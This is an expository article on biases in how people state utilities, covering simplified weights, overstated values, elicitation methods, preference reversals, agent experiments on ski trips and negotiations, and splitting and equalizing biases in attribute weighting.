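# Biases in Stating Utilities: Simplified Preferences and Overstated Wants

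## Stating a utility and what can go wrong

Biases in stated utilities are systematic errors in what people report when asked how much they value things. Decision analysts ask so they can recommend an option, survey researchers so they can estimate the value of clean air or a medical treatment, and software designers so a program can choose, bargain or schedule for a user. Two errors recur in the research. People leave out part of what they care about, and they overstate the value of what they want. Calling either one an error requires some standard for the person's true utility, and studies use quite different standards.

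### Utility, attributes and weights

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Utility elicitation means finding out a person's function by asking questions or observing choices. Outcomes usually differ in several respects at once, and each such respect is an attribute. Someone looking for a flat might care about four of them: rent, size, commute and noise. The most common model scores each attribute separately and adds up the scores:

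U(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i (a rent of €900, for example), vᵢ converts that level to a value between 0 (the worst level on offer) and 1 (the best), and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The weights sum to 1. The calculation for an imaginary renter and two flats might look like this.

| Attribute, worst to best on offer | Weight | Flat A | Value | Flat B | Value |
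|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, €1,300 to €800 | 0.4 | €900 | 0.8 | €1,100 | 0.4 |
| Commute, 60 to 10 minutes | 0.3 | 40 minutes | 0.4 | 20 minutes | 0.8 |
| Size, 40 to 80 m² | 0.2 | 50 m² | 0.25 | 70 m² | 0.75 |
| Noise, main road to quiet courtyard | 0.1 | courtyard | 1 | main road | 0 |

Flat A scores 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.59 and flat B scores 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.55, so this renter does better with A.

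A weight is how much the full range of one attribute counts in the total, relative to the other attributes. It is easy to misread as the attribute's general importance. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe weights as scaling constants that ought to change with the range, and report that people fail to adjust them properly. If the rents on offer ran only from €850 to €1,100, half the old range, the weight of rent relative to the other three attributes should halve too. The additive form is also limited because it assumes that attributes do not interact. If noise bothers the renter more in a small flat, where there is no second room to retreat to, no set of four weights will describe the preference exactly.

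The numbers 0.59 and 0.55 have no absolute meaning. A utility function still describes the same preferences if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant. With U′ = 100U + 20, the flats score 79 and 75, and A still leads. Choices between gambles also stay the same, because the average utility of each gamble is rescaled in the same way. Ratios can change, however, so "twice as good" means nothing on such a scale. Comparing one person's 59 with another's 40 requires first setting a common zero and unit.

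A ranking of the flats shows which one the renter prefers, which is ordinal information. Cardinal information also shows by how much, and a program needs it whenever it has to weigh a small gain against a large loss elsewhere.

### Ways of asking

Analysts can elicit a person's utilities with any of several tasks, all of which should give the same result if the person has a settled utility function.

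- In direct rating, the renter scores each flat from 0 to 10, or splits 100 points among the attributes. It is quick. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise against the points version, in which people judge importance without regard to the range.
- In swing weighting, the renter imagines a flat at the worst level of everything and picks the one attribute to move from worst to best first. That swing gets 100 points and the others get points in proportion. Scores of 100 for rent, 75 for commute, 50 for size and 25 for noise give the weights in the table once the analyst divides by their total.
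- In matching, the renter fills in a blank so that two options become equally good. Asked what rent would make flat B as good as flat A, this renter should answer €1,050.
- In a choice task, the renter only picks A or B. One answer gives ordinal information and nothing more, but an analyst can estimate weights from many of them.
- In a gamble task, the analyst sets a sure amount S against a lottery that pays G with probability p and a lower amount L otherwise, and looks for the point at which the person does not mind which one they get.

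At that point of indifference, U(S) = pU(G) + (1 − p)U(L). The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the analyst can set U(L) = 0 and U(G) = 1, which makes U(S) = p. The analyst fixes three of the four quantities S, G, L and p, and the person supplies the fourth, so there are four versions of the task. In the two common versions, the person supplies either S, the certainty equivalent, or p, the probability equivalent.

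Expected-utility theory, which holds that people rank gambles by their average utility, implies that both versions trace the same curve. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, found otherwise when they went back over utility curves that earlier researchers had published. Where the researchers had asked for sure amounts, 16 of the 17 curves for results below the person's target were convex, the shape of someone who seeks risk. Where they had asked for probabilities, 9 of 11 were concave, the shape of someone who avoids it. The published version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), demonstrates five such influences in experiments:

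- whether the analyst asks for a sure amount or a probability;
- which probabilities and sums the lottery contains;
- whether gains and losses come together or apart;
- whether the person takes on a risk or passes it on;
- how the analyst words the situation.

The three authors concluded that it is hard to speak of *the* utility function of a given person.

The older studies put the two questions to different people, so the contrast between those curves could have come from the samples. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked the same people both questions, one after the other, and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Random errors could not explain the pattern, and neither could strategic answering on its own. Their preferred explanation is that people asked for a probability shift their reference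 point and start to treat the sure amount as already theirs, so the lottery looks like a chance of losing it.

The bias persists even when people are paid according to their choices. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, split 136 students into two groups, used neutral wording and paid each student for one randomly drawn choice. Those who compared a fixed gamble with changing sure amounts were nearly risk-neutral. Those who compared a fixed sure amount with changing gambles were three to four times as likely to be risk-averse, and results from another 76 people who did both tasks went in the same direction. An analyst cannot correct the bias by subtracting a constant because, according to *Bias in Utility Assessments*, its size and direction depend on the gamble, and a suggested starting number can change them again.

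### Two distortions and three sources of error

Simplification means reporting or applying a utility function with fewer distinctions than the true one. If the renter forgets about noise, flat A's score drops to 0.49 while B's stays at 0.55, so the renter takes B, the wrong flat. Giving all four attributes the same weight is also a simplification, but here it happens to lead to the right choice, with A scoring 0.61 and B 0.49.

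Overstatement means reporting a higher value for a wanted outcome than what a study treats as the person's true utility. A renter who has fallen for flat B might report 0.75 for it instead of 0.55. Utilities have no fixed unit, so a value can only be inflated relative to something else. If a renter doubles every number, their own choice stays the same. But if a program adds those numbers to a flatmate's to pick a flat for both, the doubling gives that renter's preferences more weight. A 2010 simulation of teams of people and software agents used formulas to represent both simplified preferences and overstated wants.

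Neither definition covers why the report is inaccurate. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's taxonomy sorts biases by cause and then by the step of an analysis that they affect. They define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer given by a formal rule of probability or utility theory. Several of the cognitive biases they list are simplifications, in which people overlook important objectives, work from an oversimplified picture of the problem, or assign weights that are too nearly equal. Others distort weights without simplifying anything. For instance, an objective gets more weight when the analyst has broken it down in more detail.

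A motivational bias arises when the desirability of an outcome or option distorts judgment. The one closest to overstatement is the "desirability of options" bias, in which people skew probabilities, consequences, values or weights in favour of the alternative they already like. Our renter, set on B, would sincerely come to feel that a short commute matters more than it does. The two authors could cite only anecdotal evidence for this bias. They also judged every motivational bias hard to correct. Of the analysts' usual remedies, they noted, only scoring rules, which reward accurate forecasts, had been tested, and the results were mixed.

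Their motivational class also includes deliberate distortion, such as a contractor's lowball cost estimate in a competitive bid. It helps to separate that case as strategic misreport, a false report made on purpose to get a better result. A renter who sincerely overrates flat B would give the same answer with nothing at stake, whereas a strategic renter knows the true value and has no reason to inflate it once the rules stop rewarding inflation. Changing the rules can therefore correct the strategic renter's report while leaving the sincere renter's unchanged. The two reports look identical in a table of numbers, so the cause of an overstatement is much harder to establish than its size.

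### The benchmark problem

All of this assumes that people have a true utility, which their stated utility can miss. Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no such utility for important, complex or unfamiliar options, and build their preferences as they answer. The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets. In one pair, offered to visitors at a Las Vegas casino, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, yet 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher selling price for the riskier one. Economists who suspected that the experimental method caused these reversals tried stronger incentives and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted.

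The same thing happens without gambling. Given two highway safety programs, 67 percent of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others had to fill in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied that choice. The data don't show which group overstated the value of a life saved. Slovic attributes most reversals to "overpricing" of the riskier bet, but he means only that price and choice disagree, without implying that the choice was the true preference.

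There is also evidence that at least some stated utilities are not improvised. Preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though people may have either discovered preferences they already had or learned new ones from the market. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* found that people's direct assessments were quite reliable and stable over two weeks in an experiment on air-pollution policies that differed in cost, illness and deaths.

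*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places the human ratings used to train language models on a spectrum from no preference at all, through preferences built on the spot, to genuine ones. Genuine preferences tend to hold over time and across equivalent wordings, predict behaviour, and fit with related attitudes. Removing the most inconsistent raters from one dataset flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Consistency does not prove that a rating measures what the researcher intended, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a retest while answering a different question.

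Designers of elicitation algorithms often assume how accurately people's answers reflect their utilities. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes a unique true utility function and error-free answers, while *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) allows for mistakes in the answers.

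If people form a preference only when they answer a question, the answer cannot misdescribe an earlier preference, but it can still conflict with other things they say or do. The 1988 reprint of *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* defines bias as this kind of inconsistency, a violation of the axioms of expected utility. This test can show that two answers conflict, but not which one to distrust. Researchers need an outside benchmark to say that an answer is too simple or too high. Studies have used four: observed use or experience, real payment, later pairwise choices, and values that the experimenter assigns.

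People can only use what is available to them, so observed use may not show what they prefer, even though it looks like the most natural measure. Someone may drive a long way to work because there is no train. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) questions how far anyone can credibly infer preferences from behaviour, and describes it as a huge advantage of stated choices that they are not limited to situations people actually face. Researchers usually measure experience through ratings as well.

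Real payment gives people a reason to answer carefully, but it doesn't give researchers a single price to compare stated values with. Across 50 studies that Sprenger cites, the median ratio of the average selling price to the average buying price for the same good was 2.6, although one experiment with careful neutral procedures found virtually no gap for university mugs. Whether a stated value counts as inflated can therefore depend on whether the researcher compares it with the buying price or the selling price. What people pay also depends on what they can afford. Paid answers are not always the better guide to what people will choose. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) reports two experiments on food choices in which unpaid ratings predicted people's later choices better than their paid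 bids did.

That last comparison treats later pairwise choices as the truth. These choices are simple to make, but people favour the most prominent attribute when they choose, as with the highway programs. Choosing may also change the preference. People often rate an option higher after picking it, though *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes a dispute over whether decades of such findings are partly a statistical artefact.

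When an experiment assigns the values, the correct answers are known exactly. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) had people act as agents for someone else whose values they knew, so any departure from those values was an error. Such an experiment can show people simplifying a utility function they have been given, but because they aren't reporting their own values, they have little reason to inflate one out of desire.

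## Experiments in which people apply values they have been given

If a renter gives noise a weight of zero, an analyst cannot tell whether the renter forgot about noise or doesn't mind it. Experimenters can remove this doubt by giving people the values to apply.

Huber and colleagues split stating a value into three steps: taking in the facts about the options, working out the right trade-offs, and expressing those trade-offs in an answer. Assigning values settles the second step in advance, and a clear display makes the first one easy, so most of the remaining error must arise in the third. People who also have to work out what they want have more chances to go wrong, so accuracy with assigned values is an upper limit on how well people can express values of any kind. The principal is the person or company whose values count, and the agent is the participant who applies them.

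### Attribute focusing, level focusing and cutoffs

An agent can simplify a known set of values in two ways. The first is attribute focusing, in which the agent pays too much attention to the most important attributes and too little to the rest. If a skier gives price 45 percent of the weight, slopes 35 percent and snow 20 percent, the agent might act as if the weights were 55, 30 and 15. One cause is the prominence effect, seen earlier in the highway programs, in which people lean towards the most important attribute when they choose. Another is scale compatibility, in which an attribute gains weight when its units match those of the answer, so price counts for more when the question asks for a price.

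Level focusing distorts differences within a single attribute. Huber and colleagues measure it by the low-end weight, the share of an attribute's value that lies between its worst and middle levels:

low-end weight = (V_middle − V_worst) / (V_best − V_worst)

With equal steps, the figure is 50 percent. Agents who put it above the true figure show negativity, an exaggerated concern with bad levels.

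Cutoffs could produce the same pattern. Huber and Klein (1991), in *Adapting Cutoffs to the Choice Environment*, define a cutoff as the minimum level an option must reach for a consumer to keep considering it. A renter who rules out every flat above €1,200 never learns that one of them is quiet and close to work. Consumers in their research set stricter cutoffs when information about an attribute was more reliable and when attributes were positively correlated. The second finding makes sense because a flat that fails on one attribute is then probably poor on the others too, so dropping it loses little.

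Klein and Bither (1987), who also had people act on someone else's values, proposed that people set cutoffs according to utility. They ignore the differences that are worth least and keep the large ones, which is reasonable if they have to ignore something. The evidence fitted this account but could not distinguish it from negativity, a tendency to focus on bad levels. The two accounts make opposite predictions when the difference in value between the worst and middle levels is smaller than the difference between the middle and best. People who ignore small differences will shrink the smaller difference further, while people who focus on bad levels will enlarge it.

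### Judging ski trips for a company

In the first of the two studies by Huber and colleagues, 80 MBA students imagined working for a company that selects and markets ski holidays. Bars on a computer screen showed how much the company valued three levels of each of five attributes. In the basic version these were total cost ($300 to $900), slope quality (a score from 70 to 90), the chance of excellent snow (50 to 90 percent), travel time (2 to 6 hours) and night life (poor to good). The attributes had weights of 36, 28, 16, 11 and 9 percent, in that order, and the value of each middle level was exactly halfway between the values of the other two. The bars stayed in view but had no numbers or ruler, so that students could not simply calculate. Each student earned $10, plus about $5 that depended on accuracy.

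Students first trained on seven choices and nine matching problems that each involved two attributes, and the program corrected their wrong answers. In one problem, the student named the price at which a trip with a 90 percent chance of good snow would be as good as a $300 trip with a 50 percent chance. The full range of snow is worth 16 points and the full $600 range of cost is worth 36, so the trip with better snow is worth about $267 more. The program gave the right answer as $570.

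Each student then made 18 judgments of each kind, in random order and with all five attributes in play:

- picking the best of three trips;
- rating a single trip from 1 to 9;
- choosing between two trips without seeing their prices, then naming the price that would make the preferred trip exactly as good as the other.

The researchers pooled the answers across students and estimated, for each task, the additive values that best reproduced them. These estimates describe the group, so an average close to the right weight could hide students who erred in opposite directions.

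Students might also have applied their own opinions about skiing. To check, the researchers randomly assigned them to four versions with the same bars but different labels. In one version, slope quality was first instead of cost, and in two others, waiting time at the lift replaced cost. The labels made little difference, so the errors probably did not come from students' own concern about price.

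The second study, with 60 other MBA students, made the values harder to apply. Cost was always the most important attribute, and its steps from worst to middle and from middle to best were still equal in value. For each of the other four attributes, one of these steps held most of the value. Half of the students saw one arrangement and half saw its reverse, so the average across the two matched the values in the first study.

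The table gives the shift from the correct figure in each task. The percentages are relative changes, so −7% means that a weight of 36 fell to about 33.

| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: weight of top attribute | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| First study: low-end weight | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| First study: seconds per judgment | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Second study: weight of top attribute | −9% | −21% | +23% |
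| Second study: low-end weight | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Second study: seconds per judgment | 48 | 20 | 53 |

### Weights pulled towards equality

In both of Huber and colleagues' studies, students greatly overweighted the top attribute when matching and underweighted it slightly, though not significantly, when choosing and rating. Earlier research on prominence had led the researchers to expect that students would overweight it when choosing, and by more than when matching.

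The students who chose and rated simplified by treating the leading attributes as closer in importance than they were. Huber and colleagues plotted the weights that students expressed against the correct weights for the three most important attributes. Perfect expression would give a slope of 1, but the average slope was 0.68 in the first study and 0.57 in the second, both significantly below 1. At those slopes, the true gap of 20 points between the first attribute (36) and the third (16) shrinks to about 14 points and 11 points. There was also some sign that students neglected the least important attribute. A footnote reports that it lost 51 percent of its weight in the first study, though its correct weight was only 9 percent, so the loss was less than five points.

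Agents shown five attributes seem to attend to several and weight those too evenly. This also saves effort, because agents who treat the main attributes as equal don't have to remember their different weights. Decision analysts report a similar evenness when people weight their own objectives, although the analysts have no chart of correct weights to compare it with. The 2010 simulation of teams of people and software agents drew on the ski study.

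To test whether careless answers could have produced the same result, the researchers simulated students who answered with varying amounts of random error. The errors made the estimated values flatter and less regular, but reproduced neither the pattern of weights nor the negativity. The researchers also considered whether students had read only the rank order of the bars. If so, the expressed order should have matched the correct one apart from random slips, but in more than 80 percent of cases the departures favoured low-end differences. They conceded that a model in which people judge bad levels more precisely than good ones could produce results that look like negativity, and saw little point in trying to distinguish that explanation from extra weight on bad levels.

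### The price of answering in prices

Matching produced the largest single error. In the first study the weight of the top attribute rose from 36 to almost 53. Huber and colleagues attribute this to scale compatibility, and think the likely mechanism is anchoring, in which the student starts from the price of the other trip and doesn't adjust it far enough. In the snow problem, if the other four weights shrink in proportion, an agent who gives cost a weight of 53 will value the better snow at about $135 instead of $267, and answer $435 instead of $570. Overweighting money leads people to put too low a dollar value on everything else. Huber and colleagues give the example of an employer who asks staff to put a dollar value on a new health benefit and gets a figure that is too low. The *relative* values of two benefits should still be accurate, since matching reproduced the other weights very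 well.

Students always matched on the most important attribute, which had the longest bar, so importance alone might have inflated its weight. Choice and rating showed no such inflation, which counts against that explanation, but having students fill in travel time or night life instead would have settled the question. Evidence from people's own weights also supports the compatibility account. Huber and colleagues cite an experiment by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) in which the derived importance of price was ten times greater when people stated all trade-offs in money than under three other methods.

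### Too much weight on bad levels

In the first study, the correct low-end weight was 50 percent for every attribute. The students' answers implied weights of about 70 percent in choice, 59 in rating and 53 in matching. Only the choice and rating weights differed significantly from 50.

When people judge by their own values, nobody can tell whether such a pattern is a mistake, because a bad level may hurt them more than a good one pleases them. Here the company's values were on the screen and the two steps were equal, so the extra weight on bad levels was an error. Huber and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are right. Students may have treated the middle level as a reference point and anything below it as a loss, and given that loss more weight than an equal gain. In choice, they may also have screened out trips with a worst level on some attribute, without considering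 whether the trips' good levels made up for it. Screening would explain why the error was larger in choice than in rating. In matching, each trip serves as the reference for the other, so students need an outside standard less.

If loss aversion is the cause, the students brought their own dislike of losses into the task. Changing the labels would reveal a personal dislike of high prices, but not a dislike of losses that applies equally to every attribute.

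The second study tested Klein and Bither's account directly. For some attributes the correct low-end weight was only 29 percent, so an agent who ignores small differences should have lowered it further, but students who chose or rated raised it. Where the correct weight was 72 percent and both mechanisms should have raised it, the bias shrank or reversed. The results gave virtually no support to the idea that cutoffs follow utility.

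They also suggest another simplification. In ratings, the two arrangements of values produced nearly the same curve, as if students treated the steps as roughly equal whatever the bars showed. That would raise the 29 and lower the 72 by similar amounts, leaving the average unchanged. Since the average low-end weight in ratings still rose by 21 percent, negativity must also have played a part. Matching reproduced the correct curves best, though it was slow and students found it the hardest of the three tasks. People's confidence in an answer is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy. In the first study, students rated their confidence at 43 out of 100 for matching and 63 for choice, the task with the most negativity.

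### Agents and people choosing for themselves

Huber and colleagues list three differences from earlier studies that might explain why they did not find prominence. The earlier studies typically used two attributes rather than five, their participants worked out their own preferences, and they showed no bars. Seeing the bars may encourage people to go through the attributes one by one. Huber and colleagues also note that people who rate or choose by their own values typically simplify more than the agents in this study did.

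The main limit of assigned values is that they show what people do once they know the right trade-offs, but not how people work out those trade-offs. A renter deciding how much noise matters has no chart to consult and must recall bad nights in an earlier flat, guess how the new street will sound and decide how much rent a quiet room is worth. The renter may overlook noise altogether at any of these steps. An agent with a chart can misuse an attribute but can hardly overlook it. The small amount of neglect in the ski study is therefore no evidence that people remember everything they care about. The paper raises the question of whether similar training and a visible display of values would help people choose for themselves, but its experiments do not test this.

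### Choices that require trade-offs

The ski study compared tasks and averaged over the trips within each, but some pairs of options are also much harder to judge than others. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) measured this with phone plans. Participants chose between two plans for a customer whose data use they knew, so the plan that was cheaper for that customer was always the right answer. The plans had two, three or four attributes, including a monthly fee, a charge for data and the cost of the device. Each participant made 50 choices, including ten repeated problems, and had a 50% chance of a bonus based on the money saved in one of those choices.

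Their measure of how easy a comparison is divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the separate differences:

ease = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σₖ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

Here βₖ is the value of one unit of attribute k, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. For example, a customer who uses 10 gigabytes a month might now pay $20 plus $3 per gigabyte, or $50 in all. A plan at $20 plus $2 per gigabyte and a plan at $35 plus $0.50 per gigabyte would each cost $40, a saving of $10. The first plan lowers the data charge by $10 and leaves the fee unchanged, so its ratio is 10/10 = 1. The second raises the fee by $15 and lowers the data charge by $25, so its ratio is 10/40 = 0.25.

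Participants contradicted their own earlier answer on about 5 percent of repeated problems when the ratio was close to 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest. At low ratios they also gave more wrong answers, responded more slowly and were less certain. These relationships did not change when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the amount at stake, so people were not merely getting careless when the plans cost nearly the same. The results also did not depend on the fewer than one in five participants who reported using a calculator. Shubatt and Yang found the same pattern of errors in an earlier set of lottery choices whose payment rules made the best answer known.

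In their model, these errors are random noise. Someone comparing two plans picks the better one more often than not, and no attribute systematically gets too much weight. The errors in the ski study were systematic. The phone data seem to contain both kinds of error. The trade-off model explained 36 percent of the variation in choice rates across problems, and a model of distorted weights, in which a given difference counts for less when the attribute varies more widely, explained 34 percent. Together they explained 42 percent. An analyst can average out noise by asking more questions, but this does not remove the effect of a distorted weight, because it affects every answer.

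Trade-off difficulty also offers a rival explanation for some effects of the response scale. In another experiment, 151 people judged lotteries by their own preferences. As with the casino bets, choice and price disagreed. People tended to choose a safe lottery (a 94 percent chance of $4.75, for example) over a risky one (a 19 percent chance of $23.50), but those who gave dollar values put the risky ones higher. Those who instead stated an equivalent chance of winning $24 valued the safe ones more highly. Scale compatibility would predict this, since a dollar answer favours the big prize and a probability answer favours the high probability. Shubatt and Yang argue instead that when people find an option hard to compare with the items on a list, their answers move towards the middle of the list. In support, they report a switch that scale compatibility alone gives no reason to expect: by one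 measure, people were 56 percent more uncertain about risky lotteries than safe ones when answering in dollars, but 16 percent less uncertain when answering in probabilities.

### Negotiating on known values

Applying known values is harder in bargaining, because the other side has preferences too. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had 32 people play a tenant negotiating a lease with a landlord played by GPT-4, a language model. A table of the tenant's payoffs for every option stayed on the screen. The negotiations covered one, three, five or seven issues. The tenants' payoffs, as a share of the maximum available, held steady up to three issues, then fell significantly at five and again at seven.

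All issues had equal weight, so this experiment cannot show whether people distort weights. It shows that participants were overloaded, but not necessarily by applying their own values. When the researchers added a display that estimated which options the landlord would accept, payoffs no longer fell significantly as the number of issues grew. The tenants could see their own values throughout, which suggests that keeping track of the landlord was part of the difficulty. But every participant negotiated first without the display and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

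In other negotiations, the agent must first turn the principal's wishes into numbers. The Polish paper *Wpływ błędów przetwarzania informacji w systemach wspomagania negocjacji na porozumienie końcowe* (Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz, 2018) examines how errors in this step affect the final deal. In the study, 286 students bargained in pairs over a recording contract, with one side representing a singer and the other a record company. Words and circles of different sizes described what each principal wanted on four issues: new songs, royalties, the contract sum and promotional concerts. The students converted these descriptions into points, which the negotiation software Inspire used to score every offer.

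Most agents got at least one ranking wrong, including 113 of the 143 who represented the singer (79 percent) and 117 of the 143 who represented the company (82 percent). Many mistakes occurred where value did not rise or fall steadily. The company preferred 14 songs, then 15, then 13, but 86 of its agents gave 13 songs at least as many points as 15, and 65 of them gave it more. Some errors look more like misreadings than simplification. The contract sum mattered more to the singer than royalties, but 58 agents scored royalties at least as high. Kersten and colleagues note that the scoring screen listed the issues in a different order from the description.

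A second class of error, which the authors call scaling errors, comes closer to simplification. It includes giving zero points to an option that has some value, or giving almost no weight to one issue and at least half the total weight to another. Of the singer's agents, 22 percent made a scaling error, as did 46 percent of the company's. These agents got worse deals for their principals. On the principal's own scale, the singer's deals averaged 68 points with a scaling error and 80 without, and the company's averaged 72 and 77. Other mistakes did not lead to worse deals. Company agents who misjudged songs or royalties in the typical ways reached better deals than those who did not, 76 points against 71, perhaps because a deal also depends on the other negotiator.

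Kersten and colleagues measured value by each circle's radius, but an agent might reasonably have used area, and a circle twice as wide has four times the area. This choice of benchmark affects the size of the gap between an agent's points and the principal's value, but not the ranking errors, since a larger circle is larger on either measure.

Agents on both sides scored their final deals higher than the deals were worth to their principals. The gap was largest for the singer's agents who had made scaling errors. They scored their deals at 77 points, when the deals were worth 68. This could happen without wishful thinking, because agents will bargain for options they have accidentally given too many points and give up those they have given too few. The final deal will therefore tend to include options they have overvalued.

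## How people weigh many attributes: weighting experiments, choice surveys and self-reports

There are no correct weights against which to check how people weigh their own preferences, so weighting experiments change the question and test whether the answers respond as they should. For example, listing one concern as two should make no difference, but widening the range of rents should change the weights by a predictable amount. If the answers fail such a test, at least one set of weights is wrong. Choice surveys and people's own accounts of how they chose provide other evidence about the same behaviour, and the results do not obviously agree.

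### Splitting one concern into two

Decision analysts often arrange what a person cares about in a value tree, with a few broad objectives at the top and the attributes that measure each one below it. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people trees with three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree, which is known as the splitting bias. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker when people judged whole options and the researchers derived the weights from those judgments. Weber and colleagues think that attributes presented in more detail attract more attention and come to mind more easily.

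Suppose the analyst asks the renter from the first section to weight two attributes, the train ride and the walk to the station, instead of "commute". A consistent renter would divide the commute's 75 points between them, perhaps 45 and 30. This renter gives each part 60, which is less than 75 but far more than half of it.

| Attribute | Points | Weight | Points after the split | Weight after the split |
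|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.34 |
| Commute | 75 | 0.30 | 60 + 60 | 0.41 |
| Size | 50 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Noise | 25 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.08 |

If flats A and B score 0.4 and 0.8 on both parts of the commute, as they did on the commute as a whole, A's total is now 0.56 and B's is 0.59. Before the split, A led by 0.59 to 0.55, so dividing the commute on the form has changed the recommendation from A to B. The larger weight may still be the right one, because a renter who thought only of the train when asked about the commute may have good reason to raise the figure once the form lists the walk too.

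Most of the early evidence consisted of averages over large groups. Pöyhönen (1998) objected in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that such averages may not describe any individual. In one of her experiments, the average weight of one objective rose from about 0.5 to 0.64 when it was split into four attributes and the other objective into two, but one participant's weight rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Individuals did show biases, but splitting an attribute lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others.

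Pöyhönen's explanation is that people's numbers reflect little more than a ranking. In the SMART method, a person gives 10 points to the least important attribute and works upwards, perhaps to 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, the same person starts at 100 and might work down to 90, 80 and 70. Both sets of numbers rank four attributes in the same order with regular steps between them, but the top attribute gets 50 percent of the weight in SMART and 29 percent in swing weighting. The analyst reads the numbers as strengths of preference, which the person may never have meant to express. Splitting an attribute adds another rank to the list, and because the weights must sum to 1, all of them change.

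Telling people about the splitting bias does not reliably remove it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tried instruction and training with local residents and students who weighted objectives for regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) report in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, a review and analysis of real cases, that the bias persisted after instruction in both that study and an earlier experiment. They add that some of Hämäläinen and Alaja's students treated the task as arithmetic and tried to calculate the bias away, so even a smaller bias might not mean that people had thought harder about what they wanted. Pöyhönen had more encouraging results from people who learned the method, but the groups were small and she called the findings very preliminary.

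### Weights that are too equal

A person who gives similar weights to attributes of very different importance shows the equalizing bias. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, trace it and the splitting bias to the same habit. They conjecture that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in each part of the tree, then adjust towards their real preferences and stop too soon. A simple version of this idea is:

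stated weight = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × true weight

Here n is the number of attributes and λ is the influence of the equal starting point, between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, a commute whose true weight is 0.30 gets a stated weight of 0.2875 when it is one of four attributes. If it is split into two halves with true weights of 0.15 each, making five attributes, each half gets 0.1625, for a total of 0.325. An analyst who asks for the weights under both layouts can use the gap of 0.0375 to calculate λ and then the true weights. Jacobi and Hobbs developed a model for estimating and correcting biases of this kind. But under the simple formula, splitting an attribute always raises its total weight, so the formula cannot describe the people in Pöyhönen's experiment whose weights fell.

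Another remedy is to choose a method that produces less equal weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods on 146 students who were choosing a form of public transport. Swing weighting, SMART and dividing up points showed more equalizing bias than the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method, which both compare attributes in pairs. In the analytic hierarchy process, people say how many times more important one attribute is than another on a scale from 1 to 9. In the best-worst method, they compare every attribute with both the most and the least important one. Grouping the attributes in a tree and weighting one branch at a time reduced the bias in all five methods.

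But steeper weights are not always more accurate. People in Pöyhönen's research used the phrase "strongly more important" about equally often (22 and 18 percent of the time) whether the analyst translated it as a ratio of 5 or of 2.33, so the same words gave much steeper weights under the first translation. The scale also limits how much weight one attribute can get, whatever the person feels. An attribute rated nine times as important as each of the others, the maximum, gets 9/12 of the weight among four attributes but only 9/18 among ten.

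The case for steeper weights is stronger where the correct weights are known. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, describe an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which SMART and swing weighting both gave minor attributes too much weight and major ones too little. The agents who judged ski trips had similarly flattened weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan's own transport study had no known correct weights, so it could show only that the best-worst method gave more weight to the important attributes and less to the unimportant ones. The earlier experiment suggests that a correction should go in this direction.

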